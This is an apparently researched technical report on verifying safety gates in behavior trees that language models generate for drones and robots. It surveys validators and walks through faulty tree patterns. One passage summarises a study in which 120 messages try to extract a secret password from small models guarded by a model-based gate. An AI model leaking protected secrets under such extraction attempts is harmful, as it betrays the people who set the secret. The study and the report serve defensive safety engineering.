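# Formally verifying safety gates in behavior trees that execute LLM-generated plans

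## What are behavior trees and safety gates?

A behavior tree is a controller that selects what a robot, game character or software agent does next. Its leaves are actions and checks, and its inner nodes determine which of them run and in what order. A program runs through the tree repeatedly, often many times a second, so the choice can change as soon as the situation does. Programmers have long written these trees by hand, but large language models now write them too, from commands in ordinary language. The resulting tree may control a drone or a robot arm in a room with people, so designers guard dangerous actions with checks called safety gates. One way to find out whether the gates work is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of the system has a stated property.

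### How a tree runs

Each pass through a behavior tree begins with a signal at the root, called a tick. The root passes it to its children, which may pass it to theirs, and so on down to the leaves. In *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017), a node executes if and only if it receives a tick. It then immediately returns one of three values to its parent: *success* if it has achieved its goal, *failure* if it has not or cannot, and *running* if it is still working.

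Safety checks during long actions depend on the third value, running. Flying to a waypoint may take a minute, but the flying node returns running without holding up the tree. The flight continues in the background, and the next tick can check the battery again. Some early versions of behavior trees had no running value. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020) points out that an agent that reconsiders only when its current task ends cannot respond to a fire alarm or a breached safety margin before then.

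The classical formulation has six kinds of node:

| Node | On a tick | Success | Failure | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | ticks its children in order, stops at the first that does not succeed | all children succeed | one child fails | one child is running |
| Fallback, or selector | ticks its children in order, stops at the first that does not fail | one child succeeds | all children fail | one child is running |
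| Parallel | ticks all N children | at least M succeed | more than N − M fail | otherwise |
| Decorator | applies a rule to its single child | depends on the rule | depends on the rule | depends on the rule |
| Condition | tests a statement | it is true | it is false | never |
| Action | does something | done | impossible to complete | under way |

A sequence behaves much like a logical "and" and a fallback like an "or", except that order matters and later children may get no tick. A designer can therefore block an action by putting a condition before it in a sequence. If the condition fails, the sequence does not tick the action.

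*A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (Ingrand, 2025) includes a survey drone example that uses both parallel nodes and decorators. A parallel node runs the camera survey while the drone flies through a list of waypoints, and the node succeeds if either task succeeds. Elsewhere in the tree, a decorator turns any result of an emergency landing into a failure, because if the landing returned success, the sequence above it would continue the mission.

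Nodes also differ in where they resume after a child returns running. On the next tick, a reactive node starts again from its first child, while a node with memory goes straight back to the running one.

Nodes share data by reading and writing a common memory called the blackboard. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the verification tool of that name, separates the blackboard from the environment, which covers everything outside the tree's control. In the paper's example, a drone keeps its chosen direction on the blackboard, but its position belongs to the environment. The paper also assumes that the environment changes only between ticks, which greatly simplifies proofs and is reasonable as long as ticks are short.

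### Two ticks of a small drone

Suppose a drone should fly to a waypoint while its battery holds out, and land otherwise. A reactive tree for this needs five nodes:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── Condition: battery above 20%
│   └── Action: fly to waypoint
└── Action: land
```

At the first tick, the battery is at 21 percent. The fallback ticks the sequence, which ticks the battery condition. The condition returns success, so the sequence ticks the flying action. The drone sets off, and the action returns running. The sequence therefore returns running, and the fallback does the same without ticking the landing action.

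By the second tick, the battery has dropped to 19 percent. The tick follows the same path to the condition, which now returns failure. The sequence then returns failure without ticking the flying action. The fallback ticks its other child, the drone begins its descent, and the landing action returns running. The flight from the first tick is still under way in the background, so the software that executes the tree has to halt it.

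The tree has a flaw common in first drafts. Batteries often recover a little when the load drops, so the reading may rise back to 21 percent during the descent, and the drone sets off again. Colledanchise and Ögren describe the same fault in a robot that recharges whenever its battery falls to 20 percent. It charges to just over 20 percent, goes back to work, and soon returns to the charger. They fix this by making the robot continue to 100 percent once it starts charging.

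### From video games to generated plans

Behavior trees come from the computer game industry. Programmers there shared the ideas through conference talks and partly documented blog posts, so no one knows for certain who had them first, but Iovino and colleagues single out the work of Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern and that of Damian Isla. In *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI*, Isla (2005) describes a structure of about 50 behaviors for the game's characters. Its most common decision rule was a prioritized list, in which the first behavior that can run does so and any behavior higher on the list can interrupt it on a later tick. A reactive fallback works in much the same way.

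Roboticists adopted behavior trees some years later. In 2012, Ögren argued for using them to control drones in *Increasing Modularity of UAV Control Systems using Computer Game Behavior Trees*. The usual alternative was a state machine, in which the designer lists every permitted switch from one mode to another. With n modes there can be about n² switches, and removing a mode means revising all the switches to and from it. In a behavior tree, the positions of the nodes determine the switches. A designer can insert any tree into another as a branch, and the result is still a valid tree. Nav2, a popular navigation system for robots, now uses behavior trees.

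Systems engineers also use the term "behavior trees" for Geoff Dromey's diagram notation for the written requirements of large systems. That notation has its own semantics and its own work on model checking, so a literature search can return papers on both kinds. The rest of this report does not use Dromey's notation.

The properties that appealed to game programmers also suit plans from a language model. The vocabulary is small, every node has the same interface, and a model can write or replace one branch without touching the rest. A person can also read the resulting tree. *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agents* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026) says that, unlike neural networks that turn camera images directly into movements, behavior trees have explicit control flow and recovery steps, which operators can inspect before, during and after execution.

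Easy composition can help or harm safety, though. Ögren describes a combat drone whose highest-priority branch avoids collisions with the ground, and notes that adding a lower-priority action under the same selector cannot weaken that branch. He is right, but his argument doesn't cover an action added at higher priority, and the tree stays valid in both cases.

### Safety gates and where they can sit

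A safety gate is a check that must succeed before a given action may start or continue. The battery condition in the small drone tree is an example. The definition must include "continue" because a drone that checks its battery only once, on the ground, has no gate on the rest of its flight.

Software agents need gates as well. Serbinowska and colleagues list computer network defense among the current uses of behavior trees. An agent defending a network might disconnect an infected machine, and a sensible gate would first check that a hospital's patient monitors don't depend on that machine. The tree stays the same, except that the leaf calls a network command instead of a motor.

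The system that Salfity and colleagues built shows how a command becomes an action. An operator types a request, such as to search the pantry and then the desk for snacks and bring them to the dining room. A coding agent, which is a language model that can use software tools, asks the robot for a list of its skills with their parameters, the kinds of node it accepts and, optionally, some ready-made fragments of tree. The agent then writes a tree and submits it. Software on the robot checks that the tree parses, uses only permitted nodes, refers only to skills that exist and gives them parameters of the right type. If a check fails, the agent gets the errors back and tries again. Once every check passes, the robot starts ticking the tree.

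A safety gate can sit at three points along this route. The most visible is the tree itself, where the gate is a condition checked before the action. A prover can analyze it there, but the language model writes the tree and may leave the gate out or put it in the wrong branch.

A programmer can instead put the check in the action's code, so that the flying skill does not start, or aborts, below 20 percent. In the system just described, the agent can choose skills, set their parameters and arrange the control flow, but it cannot change a skill's code, so it cannot change this gate. However, the tree no longer shows the gate, so a proof about the tree has to assume that the gate works. Colledanchise and Ögren regard the division of work between the tree and its actions as an open design question, to be settled case by case.

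The last place for a gate is outside the tree, between the action and the motors, where a separate program blocks commands that break a rule.

Validation differs from a safety gate, although Salfity and colleagues call their validation step a gate. It happens once, before the first tick, when the battery level ten minutes later is still unknown.

### Stating what should be proved

Before anyone can prove that a gate works, someone has to specify which properties must hold. Computer scientists divide these into safety and liveness properties. As *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) informally puts it, a safety property stipulates that some "bad thing" does not happen during execution, and a liveness property stipulates that a good thing eventually does. "The drone never flies on a critical battery" is a safety property, and "the drone eventually lands" is a liveness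 property. Many everyday requirements combine the two. For example, "the drone stays in the air until it reaches the pad" means that it never comes down anywhere else first and that it eventually reaches the pad.

Both kinds are necessary. A drone that never leaves the ground satisfies every safety property about flight.

The simplest safety properties are invariants, statements that hold in every state the system can reach. "The drone's height is at most 80 meters" is an invariant because a single state is enough to test it. "The drone does not take off before a battery check has succeeded" is also a safety property, but a single state in which the drone is flying is not enough to test it unless the system keeps a record of the check.

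Engineers write these properties in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes one run of the system at a time, and a system satisfies an LTL formula when all its runs do. Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the branching of possible futures. The "tree" in its name refers to those branches, not to behavior trees.

| Formula | Logic | Meaning | Drone example |
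|---|---|---|---|
| G p | LTL | p always holds | G (flying → battery above 20%): whenever the drone flies, it has enough charge |
| F p | LTL | p eventually holds | F landed: the drone lands sooner or later |
| X p | LTL | p holds at the next step | G (battery low → X landing): a low battery leads to landing one step later |
| AG p | CTL | in every future, p always holds | AG (height ≤ 80): no possible flight goes above 80 meters |
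| AF p | CTL | in every future, p eventually holds | AF at goal: whatever happens, the drone gets there |
| EF p | CTL | a future exists in which p eventually holds | EF at goal: the drone can get there |
| AG EF p | CTL | from every reachable state, a future exists in which p eventually holds | AG EF at goal: the drone never gets into a position from which the goal is out of reach |

In these examples a step is one tick. The last rows are easy to confuse. Serbinowska and colleagues illustrate the difference with a drone that moves north, south, east or west on a grid, where nothing in the tree makes it prefer the direction of its goal. The claim that the drone eventually reaches the goal in every future (AF) is false, since it might go north and south forever, but the claim that it can always still reach the goal (AG EF) is true. A drone that chose at random would almost certainly arrive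 eventually, but the checker takes every possible path into account, however unlikely. Engineers usually want this for a safety gate, but it can be too strict for checking that a task makes progress.

The endless trip north and south is a counterexample, a run of the model that breaks the property. Model checking searches all the model's states and either proves the property or produces a counterexample. A counterexample to a safety property can be very short. For example, the drone is flying on a good battery at tick one, and at tick two the battery is critical and the drone is still flying. A counterexample to a liveness property must be a run that never ends, which a tool can show as a loop.

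Even if a language model writes a tree with a battery check before the flying action, the drone may still fly on an empty battery because ticks can skip the check. Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt Ingrand's drone controller as closely as their tool allowed and found a run in which the battery becomes critical, the tree resumes a branch that was already running, and the drone does not land.

The check may also test the wrong thing. Colledanchise and Ögren say their 20 percent rule protects the robot only while the main task keeps it close enough to the charger for 20 percent to cover the trip back. If a model writes 10 instead of 20, the condition is still well-formed but may leave the robot with too little charge to return.

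The action can also keep running after the check has run, tested the right thing and failed as it should. Behavior trees have no agreed rule for actions that are still running when the node above them has failed, so Ingrand had to define one in his version. Each action needs its own stopping code, and if that code is missing or slow, the motors keep turning after the tree has moved on. The central question is whether a proof can rule out all three failures in a tree that a language model has just written, or has changed since the last proof.

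## What do systems that generate trees with language models check today?

Most systems that generate behavior trees with a language model check each tree before the robot runs it. Nearly all of these checks are validation, which covers only the tree's form. Verification determines what the running tree can do in every situation that a model of the world allows. A few systems do check generated plans against temporal logic, including *As You Wish* (2026), a mission planner for farm robots.

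### Checking a tree against the robot's contract

Salfity and colleagues built one of the more thorough validators. Before writing a tree, their coding agent queries the robot, which returns a "contract" that a developer wrote in advance. The contract describes what the robot can do and when each skill succeeds, fails or keeps running. Optional templates, which are ready-made tree fragments, cover common jobs such as trying several places in turn until the robot finds an object.

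Many different trees can satisfy this contract. The contract for the simulated robot allows each sequence to have memory or not, and allows a condition to compare a blackboard entry with any kind of value. The validator therefore accepts a battery check that uses the wrong threshold or runs only once, before takeoff.

Salfity and colleagues measured validity and success separately, which makes the gap between them visible. They gave the agent 110 tasks in a simulated home: 60 that tested different structures of tree and 50 that tested different wordings. Two models took turns as the agent, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Gemma4, an open model that runs on a local machine. A task counted as a success if the world ended up in the right state, for example with the bread on the table. These are the results for the 60 structural tasks:

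| Model | Templates in the contract | First tree valid | Task succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | no | 98% | 93% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 100% | 97% |
| Gemma4 | no | 85% | 50% |
| Gemma4 | yes | 90% | 83% |

Without templates, Gemma4 never produced a valid tree for five of the tasks, even with up to five retries. The robot ran the 55 valid trees, and 25 were unsuccessful. Of those, 22 ended in an error, a failure or a timeout, usually because of a logical mistake such as reaching for an object with the gripper already full. The other three ran to the end without achieving the goal.

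Gemma4 did worst on searches, which need a fallback with the right branches in the right order. In one group of 12 tasks, the robot had to search two places for an object and, if it found the object, put it somewhere else. Gemma4 succeeded at none of these tasks without templates and at seven with templates. Safety gates consist of the same parts as these searches, so a model that misplaces a branch in a search may also misplace a battery check in a safety gate.

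The gap was much smaller for Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may close it. Even then, a high success rate would be weak evidence about gates, because the simulator compared only the state of the world before and after the run. A robot that did something dangerous on the way to the table would still pass if the bread ended up there.

The 14 tasks on a physical robot, a wheeled Husarion Panther, came closer to testing what happens in between. One task was to drive to an elevator, back up and retry if the way was blocked, and return to the lab after three attempts. The testers blocked the robot three times and watched what it did. This exercises branches that an ordinary run would never reach, but only in situations the testers think to stage. The testers also found valid trees that did something slightly different from the request. For instance, when asked to pan back and forth, the robot spun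 continuously.

Ten further requests were for things the robot could not do, such as speaking or counting objects, so the agent should have refused them. Sonnet 4.6 refused seven of the ten both in simulation and on the physical robot, while Gemma4 refused five in simulation and seven on the robot. In most of the other cases, the agent wrote a valid tree for something similar. For "call the elevator", for example, it sent the robot to the elevator to wait. The validator accepts such a tree because it compares the tree with the contract, not with the request. Similarly, if an operator asks for a gate that checks something the robot has no sensor for, the model might substitute the nearest check available.

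### Whitelists and command filters

Some systems also check the request. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) describes one that turns spoken or typed commands into trees for swarms of simple robots. A safety classifier first rejects commands that are unsafe or unrelated to the robots' work. If a command passes, a language model writes the tree in XML, a text format made of nested tags. A parser then rejects the output if it contains anything other than XML, has a malformed tag, lacks a required part or uses a node that is not on a whitelist.

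However, the classifier checks only the command. "Fly to the far field and back" is a harmless request, but whether the resulting tree checks the battery depends on the model that writes it. Majeed and Majid did not test the classifier separately on unsafe commands, so its error rate in this setting is unknown.

They did measure how often the parser accepted a tree. When their chosen model, Falcon3-Instruct-10B, was given the instructions and the whitelist but no example tree, the parser accepted none of its 50 outputs. After fine-tuning (further training) on 2,063 synthetic pairs of commands and trees, the parser accepted 72 percent. Without fine-tuning, the model reached 86 percent with one example in its prompt, so much of its trouble was with the format.

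All eleven models that Majeed and Majid compared were small, with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters, and were compressed to 4 bits per parameter to run on modest hardware. The zero is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do. At least 98 percent of Sonnet 4.6's first trees were valid in the simulated home.

Majeed and Majid call acceptance by the parser necessary but not sufficient for a correct tree. They compared the generated trees with reference trees but did not score whether the swarm carried out the task. They say that their system does not yet prove safety at run time, and they leave formal safety verification to future work. For real deployments, they would add operator approval, emergency stops and runtime monitors.

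*BTGenBot-2* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) uses a similar parser and whitelist to check trees written by a model with only one billion parameters. If a tree is malformed or contains an unknown node or action, the model has to write another. The whitelist is useful because even GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, tested on the same tasks without examples or validators, used actions that the robot did not have in 8 to 12 percent of them.

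Their benchmark has 52 tasks. With the validators on and no example in the prompt, all 52 trees were valid and 47 reached the goal. Three human experts also judged whether the logic of each tree matched the task. They approved 94 percent of the trees, the same share as without the validators. When the prompt included an example, they approved 98 percent with the validators and 94 percent without.

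BTGenBot-2 also has a runtime validator. When a leaf fails and no fallback or retry in the tree handles the failure, the language model rewrites the failed branch. The software puts the new branch through the same check of form, then inserts it into the tree. Izzo and colleagues designed this to repair errors, but a safety gate also returns failure when it correctly blocks an action. The system could then ask the model to rewrite the branch, and a replacement without the gate would pass the check of form.

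Other recent systems check about as much or less. *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) relies on the prompt to keep the model to the permitted nodes. *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026) reports how many trees parse and how many have missing or extra fields, and a person then judges whether the robot did the task. *Real2Sim via Active Perception with Behavior Trees Automatically Generated by VLMs* (2026) includes safety in its success measure by counting a run that triggers a safety abort as a failure, but it applies this measure only after the tree has run.

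### Looking for a guard

A script can also check whether the tree contains a particular guard. *ORDER* (Sathi and Tiwari, 2026) does this in a benchmark for robot arms that handle colored objects. Sathi and Tiwari invented the benchmark's physical laws, including which objects are hazardous and in what order the arm may safely move them, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. When one object lies on top of another, the tree needs a guard that checks whether the lower one is accessible and, if not, removes the upper one first.

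The script reports how often the trees contain this guard where the scene requires it. The benchmark uses this rate only as a score and does not block any trees. Sathi and Tiwari point out that the score measures only whether a guard is present, since a guard for the wrong object also counts.

Without access to the invented laws, GPT-4.1 produced valid trees 96 percent of the time and included the guard in every scene that needed one. It scored 0.48 on the order of the objects, where 1 is perfect and a random order gets 0.5. An invalid tree counts as zero, so its valid trees did about as well as chance. Neither the validity check nor the search for the guard revealed that the model didn't know the laws.

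A valid tree can also lack the guard. One fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, produced valid trees 89 percent of the time, but the guard appeared in only half the scenes that needed it. There were too few invalid trees to account for all the missing guards.

Enforcing the format more strictly did not help. Sathi and Tiwari tried a method that blocks any text that would break the format's grammar as the model writes, but the small models then wrote trees that compiled and expressed the wrong plan. Forcing only the opening tag and letting the model write the rest worked better.

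In their full pipeline, a person approves each tree before the arm moves. In one demonstration with four objects, a blue disc lay on a brown cube. The generated tree lacked the guard for the cube and began with a gray cylinder that should have come third. The operator noticed both mistakes, and the model fixed them after one correction. A missing guard is much easier to overlook in a larger tree, and some of the trees in Izzo and colleagues' training data have more than 150 nodes.

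### Asking a language model

A language model can also review the tree, and unlike a parser it can consider what the nodes mean. In *Behavior Tree Generation with LLM-MCTS-BT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from a plain sequence and search for improvements, such as an extra fallback or a condition before an action. After each change, a language model rates the tree from −2 to 2 on seven criteria, including safety and correctness, and the weighted average guides the search. The paper describes no parser or formal check. The method completed 82.5 percent of 40 simulated household tasks with full information about the environment and 75 percent without it.

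An average is a poor way to enforce a safety gate because high ratings elsewhere can offset a low one for safety. With equal weights, a tree rated −2 for safety and 2 for everything else still averages about 1.4. The search also uses these ratings in place of simulated runs, so a dangerous branch that the reviewer misses is not tested again.

In an earlier system, a language model acts as the gate. *Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents* (Kelley, 2024) introduced Dendron, a library for building agents from hand-written behavior trees whose nodes can call language models. In one experiment, the agent had to keep a password secret. A condition node used a model to check whether the user was trying to get the password. If so, the tree gave a safe reply. Otherwise, it ticked the node in which a model answered the user.

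Kelley tested six small models with 120 messages designed to extract the password. Without the gate, the models kept it secret in 23 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the model. When each model also served as its own gate, the range was 96 to 100 percent. Kelley then used the model that best detected such messages as the gate for the other five. Four of them still kept the password secret at least 96 percent of the time, but one fell to 56 percent, and Kelley could not explain why.

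The tree guarantees that the condition is checked before the answering node runs, but the language model in the condition can misjudge a message, and any attack it misses goes straight to the answering node. Kelley leaves the formal analysis of trees that contain language models to future work.

### A valid tree that runs a saw next to a person

An invented example shows what all these checks can miss. A workshop robot can run a saw at two speeds, and a sensor detects whether anyone is in the work area. Its owner types: "Cut the board on the fast setting, but only if the work area is clear. If that doesn't work, use the slow setting." The language model writes this tree, with reactive nodes:

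```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── Condition: work area clear
│   └── Action: run saw (speed: fast)
└── Action: run saw (speed: slow)
```

At the first tick, the work area is empty. The condition returns success, the saw starts on the fast setting, and the action returns running. Before the second tick, someone walks up to the saw. The condition now returns failure, so the sequence does too. The fallback ticks its other child, and the saw keeps cutting on the slow setting with a person beside it.

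The tree would pass every fixed check described so far. The command is harmless, the file parses, all the nodes are permitted, the saw skill exists and both speeds are allowed values. A script that looks for the work area condition would find it. A test in an empty workshop would end with a neatly cut board. A language model or a careful operator might notice the problem, but neither is certain to.

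The mistake comes from the word "that" in the command. The owner meant the slow setting for a board that the fast setting couldn't cut. But a node that fails doesn't return a reason, so the fallback tries the next option whether the wood is too hard or someone is in the work area. The designer of the small drone tree, which has the same shape, wants this behavior because the next option there is to land.

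The repair is to put the condition in front of both actions:

```
Sequence
├── Condition: work area clear
└── Fallback
    ├── Action: run saw (speed: fast)
    └── Action: run saw (speed: slow)
```

Both trees have the same five nodes with the same parameters, so a validator that checks nodes and parameters one by one will accept either. Model checking can distinguish them because the property G (saw running → work area clear) fails for the original tree, with the two ticks above as the counterexample. The property holds for the repaired tree if the sensor is correct, nobody enters between ticks, and the saw stops as soon as the tree halts it.

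Another solution is to prevent the language model from altering the gate. *BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose one skill at a time and set its parameters, but each skill is a behavior tree that a developer wrote beforehand. The skills that move the robot recheck their guards on every tick, and the model cannot change or disable those guards. In the workshop, the saw skill would contain the work area check, so it would apply at both speeds. In a comparison of earlier systems, Hübel and colleagues rate the guards of BTGenBot-2 and of Salfity and colleagues' system as only partial.

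They tested the design on a four-legged robot. In nine interventions while the robot was moving, the commanded speed dropped to zero a median of 19 milliseconds after the system registered the intervention, although the legs took longer to stop. When the model went on to choose another action, it took more than three seconds, which is far too long for an emergency stop. The trade-off is that the model can only combine existing skills, and a developer has to write the right guards for each skill in advance.

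## When does a gate control the action behind it?

Both versions of the saw tree contain the work area check, but only the repaired version keeps the saw off when someone is standing there. The versions differ in the route a tick must take to reach the saw. A designer can write that route as a logical condition, called the guard formula, and compare it with the condition the gate should enforce.

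### Deriving the guard formula

The guard formula of a node is the condition under which the node gets a tick. Suppose for now that every sequence and fallback is reactive, and that the world stays still during a tick. The formula then follows from the definitions of the nodes:

| The node's parent | The node gets a tick when |
|---|---|
| none (it is the root) | always |
| Sequence | the parent gets a tick and every earlier sibling succeeds |
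| Fallback | the parent gets a tick and every earlier sibling fails |
| Parallel | the parent gets a tick |
| Decorator | the parent gets a tick |

The last row holds for decorators that only change a result, such as one that swaps success and failure. A decorator that sometimes does not tick its child adds its own condition.

The formula for an action uses "and" to join all the conditions on the path from the root to that action. When an earlier sibling is a whole branch, its children determine its result.

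In the faulty saw tree, the slow saw comes after a sequence that contains the work area check and the fast saw. It gets a tick when that sequence fails:

guard(slow saw) = (area not clear) or (area clear and fast saw failed)

A person in the work area makes this true, so the tick goes through. In the repaired tree, the check comes before both speeds:

guard(slow saw) = (area clear) and (fast saw failed)

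The gate controls the action if the action's guard formula implies the gate's condition, meaning that no combination of results makes the formula true while the condition is false. A reader can check this by hand for a tree of this size, and a program can search the combinations for a larger one. If the same action appears at several leaves, each leaf needs its own check, because a single ungated leaf can start the saw.

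Each step down from the root can only add conditions for reaching an action. A working gate inside a branch therefore still works wherever someone inserts the branch, and a designer can also reserve a position behind a gate for a generated subtree.

This formula already appears in the literature under other names. Sprague and Ögren (2021), in *Continuous-Time Behavior Trees as Discontinuous Dynamical Systems*, define a node's "influence region" as the set of states in which the guard formula holds. In their example, a robot goes to the kitchen and tries to turn on lamp A, then lamp B. The influence region of lamp B contains the states in which the robot has reached the kitchen and failed to turn on lamp A. They cover only sequences and fallbacks without memory, so the row for parallel nodes above follows only from the definition of the parallel node. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*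 (2022) builds the same region step by step from a node's parent and nearest earlier sibling, and *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026) uses that version to analyze when a tree reaches its goal.

Model checking also requires the formula for when a node is active. *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (Serbinowska, Karsai and colleagues, 2024) translates a sequence A with children B and C so that C is active exactly when A is active and B has succeeded.

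### Five small trees

The five trees below all contain the same check, "battery at least 20%", and the same action, "fly". The brackets list each node's children in order.

| Name | Tree | "Fly" gets a tick when | Does the gate work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct gate | Sequence(battery, fly) | battery at least 20% | yes |
| Inverted gate | Fallback(battery, fly) | battery below 20% | no |
| Parallel gate | Parallel(battery, fly) | always | no |
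| Forced success | Sequence(ForceSuccess(battery), fly) | always | no |
| Ungated retry | Fallback(Sequence(battery, fly), Retry(fly)) | at the second leaf: battery below 20%, or the first flight failed | no |

An inverted gate allows flight only when the battery is low. The error is a single wrong word in a generated file, and a validator will accept either the correct word or the wrong one.

The parallel gate's next step depends on its threshold, the number of children that must succeed. *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotics Applications* (Ghiorzi, Henkel and colleagues, 2024) defines the nodes in Java-like code, in which a parallel node ticks all its children before it counts the results. With a threshold of two, a low battery makes the node fail, and it halts the flight it has just started. If the tree keeps ticking, the drone starts and stops its flight on every tick. A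 threshold of one is worse, because a good battery completes the node, which halts the flight, while on a low battery the drone keeps flying. The paper's prose sets the limit for failure one lower than its code does, and in this tree that difference determines whether a low battery stops the flight, so anyone verifying a tree should work from the code.

A model might add forced success to keep a mission going after a minor error. This may be harmless around a camera action, but around a gate it returns success even when the gate fails.

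The ungated retry could come from an innocent request to try again if the flight fails. The first "fly" has a working gate, but the second gets a tick whenever the sequence fails, including when the battery is low. Moving the retry behind the gate, as in Sequence(battery, Retry(fly)), solves this. The retry node that Ghiorzi and colleagues define returns running after an unsuccessful attempt, so a reactive sequence checks the battery again before the next one. If a retry node made all its attempts within a single tick, the sequence could not recheck the battery between them.

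Whether a gate controls the action behind it sometimes depends on code that the tree doesn't show. Ghiorzi and colleagues give an example tree for a robot that leads visitors to two points of interest. Its main sequence starts with Fallback(battery level, alarm), and the driving action comes later. The guard formula for driving therefore includes "the battery check succeeded or the alarm succeeded". The example doesn't specify the alarm's code. If the alarm action returns success once it has sounded, the robot sets off on a low battery. If it returns running or failure, the robot stays where it is.

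Some trees run an action to repair a failed condition, as in Fallback(battery, recharge). A proof that the gate controls the action behind it then has to assume that "recharge" returns success only when the battery is at least 20 percent charged.

### A gate that checks only once

All of this relied on reactive nodes. Now suppose the drone starts with a charge of 30 percent and loses 5 points per tick, and the tree is the correct gate, Sequence(battery, fly):

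| Tick | Charge | Reactive sequence | Sequence with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | checks, starts the flight | checks, starts the flight |
| 2 | 25% | checks, flies on | flies on |
| 3 | 20% | checks, flies on | flies on |
| 4 | 15% | check fails, halts the flight | flies on |
| 5 | 10% | | flies on |
| 6 | 5% | | flies on |
| 7 | 0% | | battery empty |

The sequence with memory would check the battery again only after the flight had succeeded or failed, and here the battery runs out first.

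The guard formula can cover memory with one more term. As *On the Implementation of Behavior Trees in Robotics* (2021) points out, a designer can build a node with memory from ordinary nodes, extra conditions and shared memory. For this gate, the tree would store a note on the blackboard when the check succeeds and skip the check as long as the note is there:

guard(fly) = (check passed earlier) or (battery at least 20%)

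Once the check has passed, the formula is true at any charge, so it implies only that the battery had 20 percent when the sequence began, not that it has 20 percent now.

Programmers introduced memory to avoid repeating finished work and to save computing time. Without memory, a reactive sequence would command a drone that has already taken off to take off again on the next tick, unless the takeoff action returns success immediately once it has finished. Colledanchise and Faconti (2023) warn that the reactive sequence in BehaviorTree.CPP, a widely used C++ library, should not have more than one asynchronous child, meaning one that works in the background and can return running.

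A mission usually needs both kinds of node, with the gate in the reactive one and the steps in the one with memory:

```
Reactive sequence
├── Condition: battery at least 20%
└── Sequence with memory
    ├── Action: take off
    ├── Action: fly to waypoint
    └── Action: take photo
```

Each tick passes the battery check before it reaches the steps, and the steps resume where they left off. Whether the gate controls the steps depends on the sequence that has the gate as a direct child. If that sequence is reactive, memory further down the tree can't cause a tick to skip the gate, because the tick has already passed it. Memory further up can't either, because a branch that resumes still begins with its own gate.

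### The same drawing in two libraries

A diagram of a behavior tree usually shows a sequence as a box with an arrow, and a generated file may just contain the word "Sequence". Neither settles whether the node has memory. Ghiorzi and colleagues compare the names in Colledanchise and Ögren's book with those in BehaviorTree.CPP. The last column adds PyTrees, a Python library:

| Behavior | Colledanchise and Ögren | BehaviorTree.CPP | PyTrees |
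|---|---|---|---|
| checks earlier children again | Sequence | ReactiveSequence | Sequence, memory off |
| resumes at the running child | Sequence with memory | Sequence | Sequence, memory on |
| checks earlier children again | Fallback | ReactiveFallback | Selector, memory off |
| resumes at the running child | Fallback with memory | Fallback | Selector, memory on |

"Sequence" therefore has opposite meanings in the book and in BehaviorTree.CPP. The file *sequence_node.cpp* in ROS (the Robot Operating System, a common software platform for robots) confirms this for BehaviorTree.CPP. Its loop starts at the stored position of the current child, and a child that returns running leaves that position unchanged. BehaviorTree.CPP also has a node called SequenceWithMemory, which has no counterpart in the book, so even that more cautious-sounding name doesn't clear up the confusion. A language model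 that learned from the book and writes for BehaviorTree.CPP could produce a gate that works in the explanation but checks its condition only once on the robot.

In PyTrees 2.1, sequences had memory by default. Version 2.4 has no default, so the programmer must choose, and its documentation recommends a sequence without memory for "conditional guards". In their paper on BehaVerify, Serbinowska and colleagues treat PyTrees sequences as reactive and say that PyTrees has nothing like the sequence with memory in BehaviorTree.CPP. However, the PyTrees source code does include a memory setting for sequences, so a proof from BehaVerify carries over only to PyTrees code with memory off.

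Implementations also differ when a more urgent branch interrupts a sequence with memory and the tree later returns to it. PyTrees starts again from the first child, so it repeats the check. In Ghiorzi and colleagues' code, halting the sequence does not reset its position, so the next tick would go straight back to the flight. Nav2's *PersistentSequence* deliberately keeps its position through a halt by storing it on the blackboard, which is useful for pausing and resuming a task. But a pause can last an hour, and the tree does not recheck the gate before resuming the action.

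Nav2 also has a PipelineSequence, which ticks the earlier children again but may move on to later children even if one of them returns running. A simple condition never returns running, so it still works as a gate. A gate that takes time, such as a camera search for people, could return running while the action behind it continues. Once every earlier sibling has succeeded, the guard formula for a PipelineSequence therefore has to replace "every earlier sibling succeeds" with "no earlier sibling fails".

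### Stopping an action that is already running

When a gate fails, the tree still has to stop the action running in the background. In Ghiorzi and colleagues' version, a reactive sequence with a failed child halts every later child that is still active. The halt signal travels down the branch to the action, which calls its own stopping code. This code may return only once the stop is complete, and the whole tree waits for it. Ghiorzi and colleagues assume stopping takes less than one tick period. If it takes longer, the tree checks no other gates in the meantime.

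For a drone, stopping cannot mean switching off the rotors. The stopping code has to leave the drone hovering until another action takes over.

Behavior tree libraries send the stop signal, but the developer of each action must write the code that stops it. According to the BehaviorTree.CPP documentation (Faconti, 2025), nodes that may return "running" should implement a halt function. In PyTrees, the developer is expected to catch the stop signal and clean up. An action with an empty stopping function still compiles, but its gate cannot stop it.

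Even a well-written halt function may only pass the request on to another program. *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification of Deliberative Policies* (Colledanchise, Cicala and colleagues, 2021) describes a service robot whose driving action, when halted, sends a separate navigation program a request to stop the wheels. Because they communicate asynchronously, the tree may move on before the navigation program processes the request. A model that assumes the robot has stopped once the action is halted leaves out this delay.

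In Ingrand's version, designers can also choose whether each node halts its running children or waits for them to finish. Waiting is useful for a camera that should finish starting up. With a safety gate, waiting would let the drone complete its flight even after the check failed.

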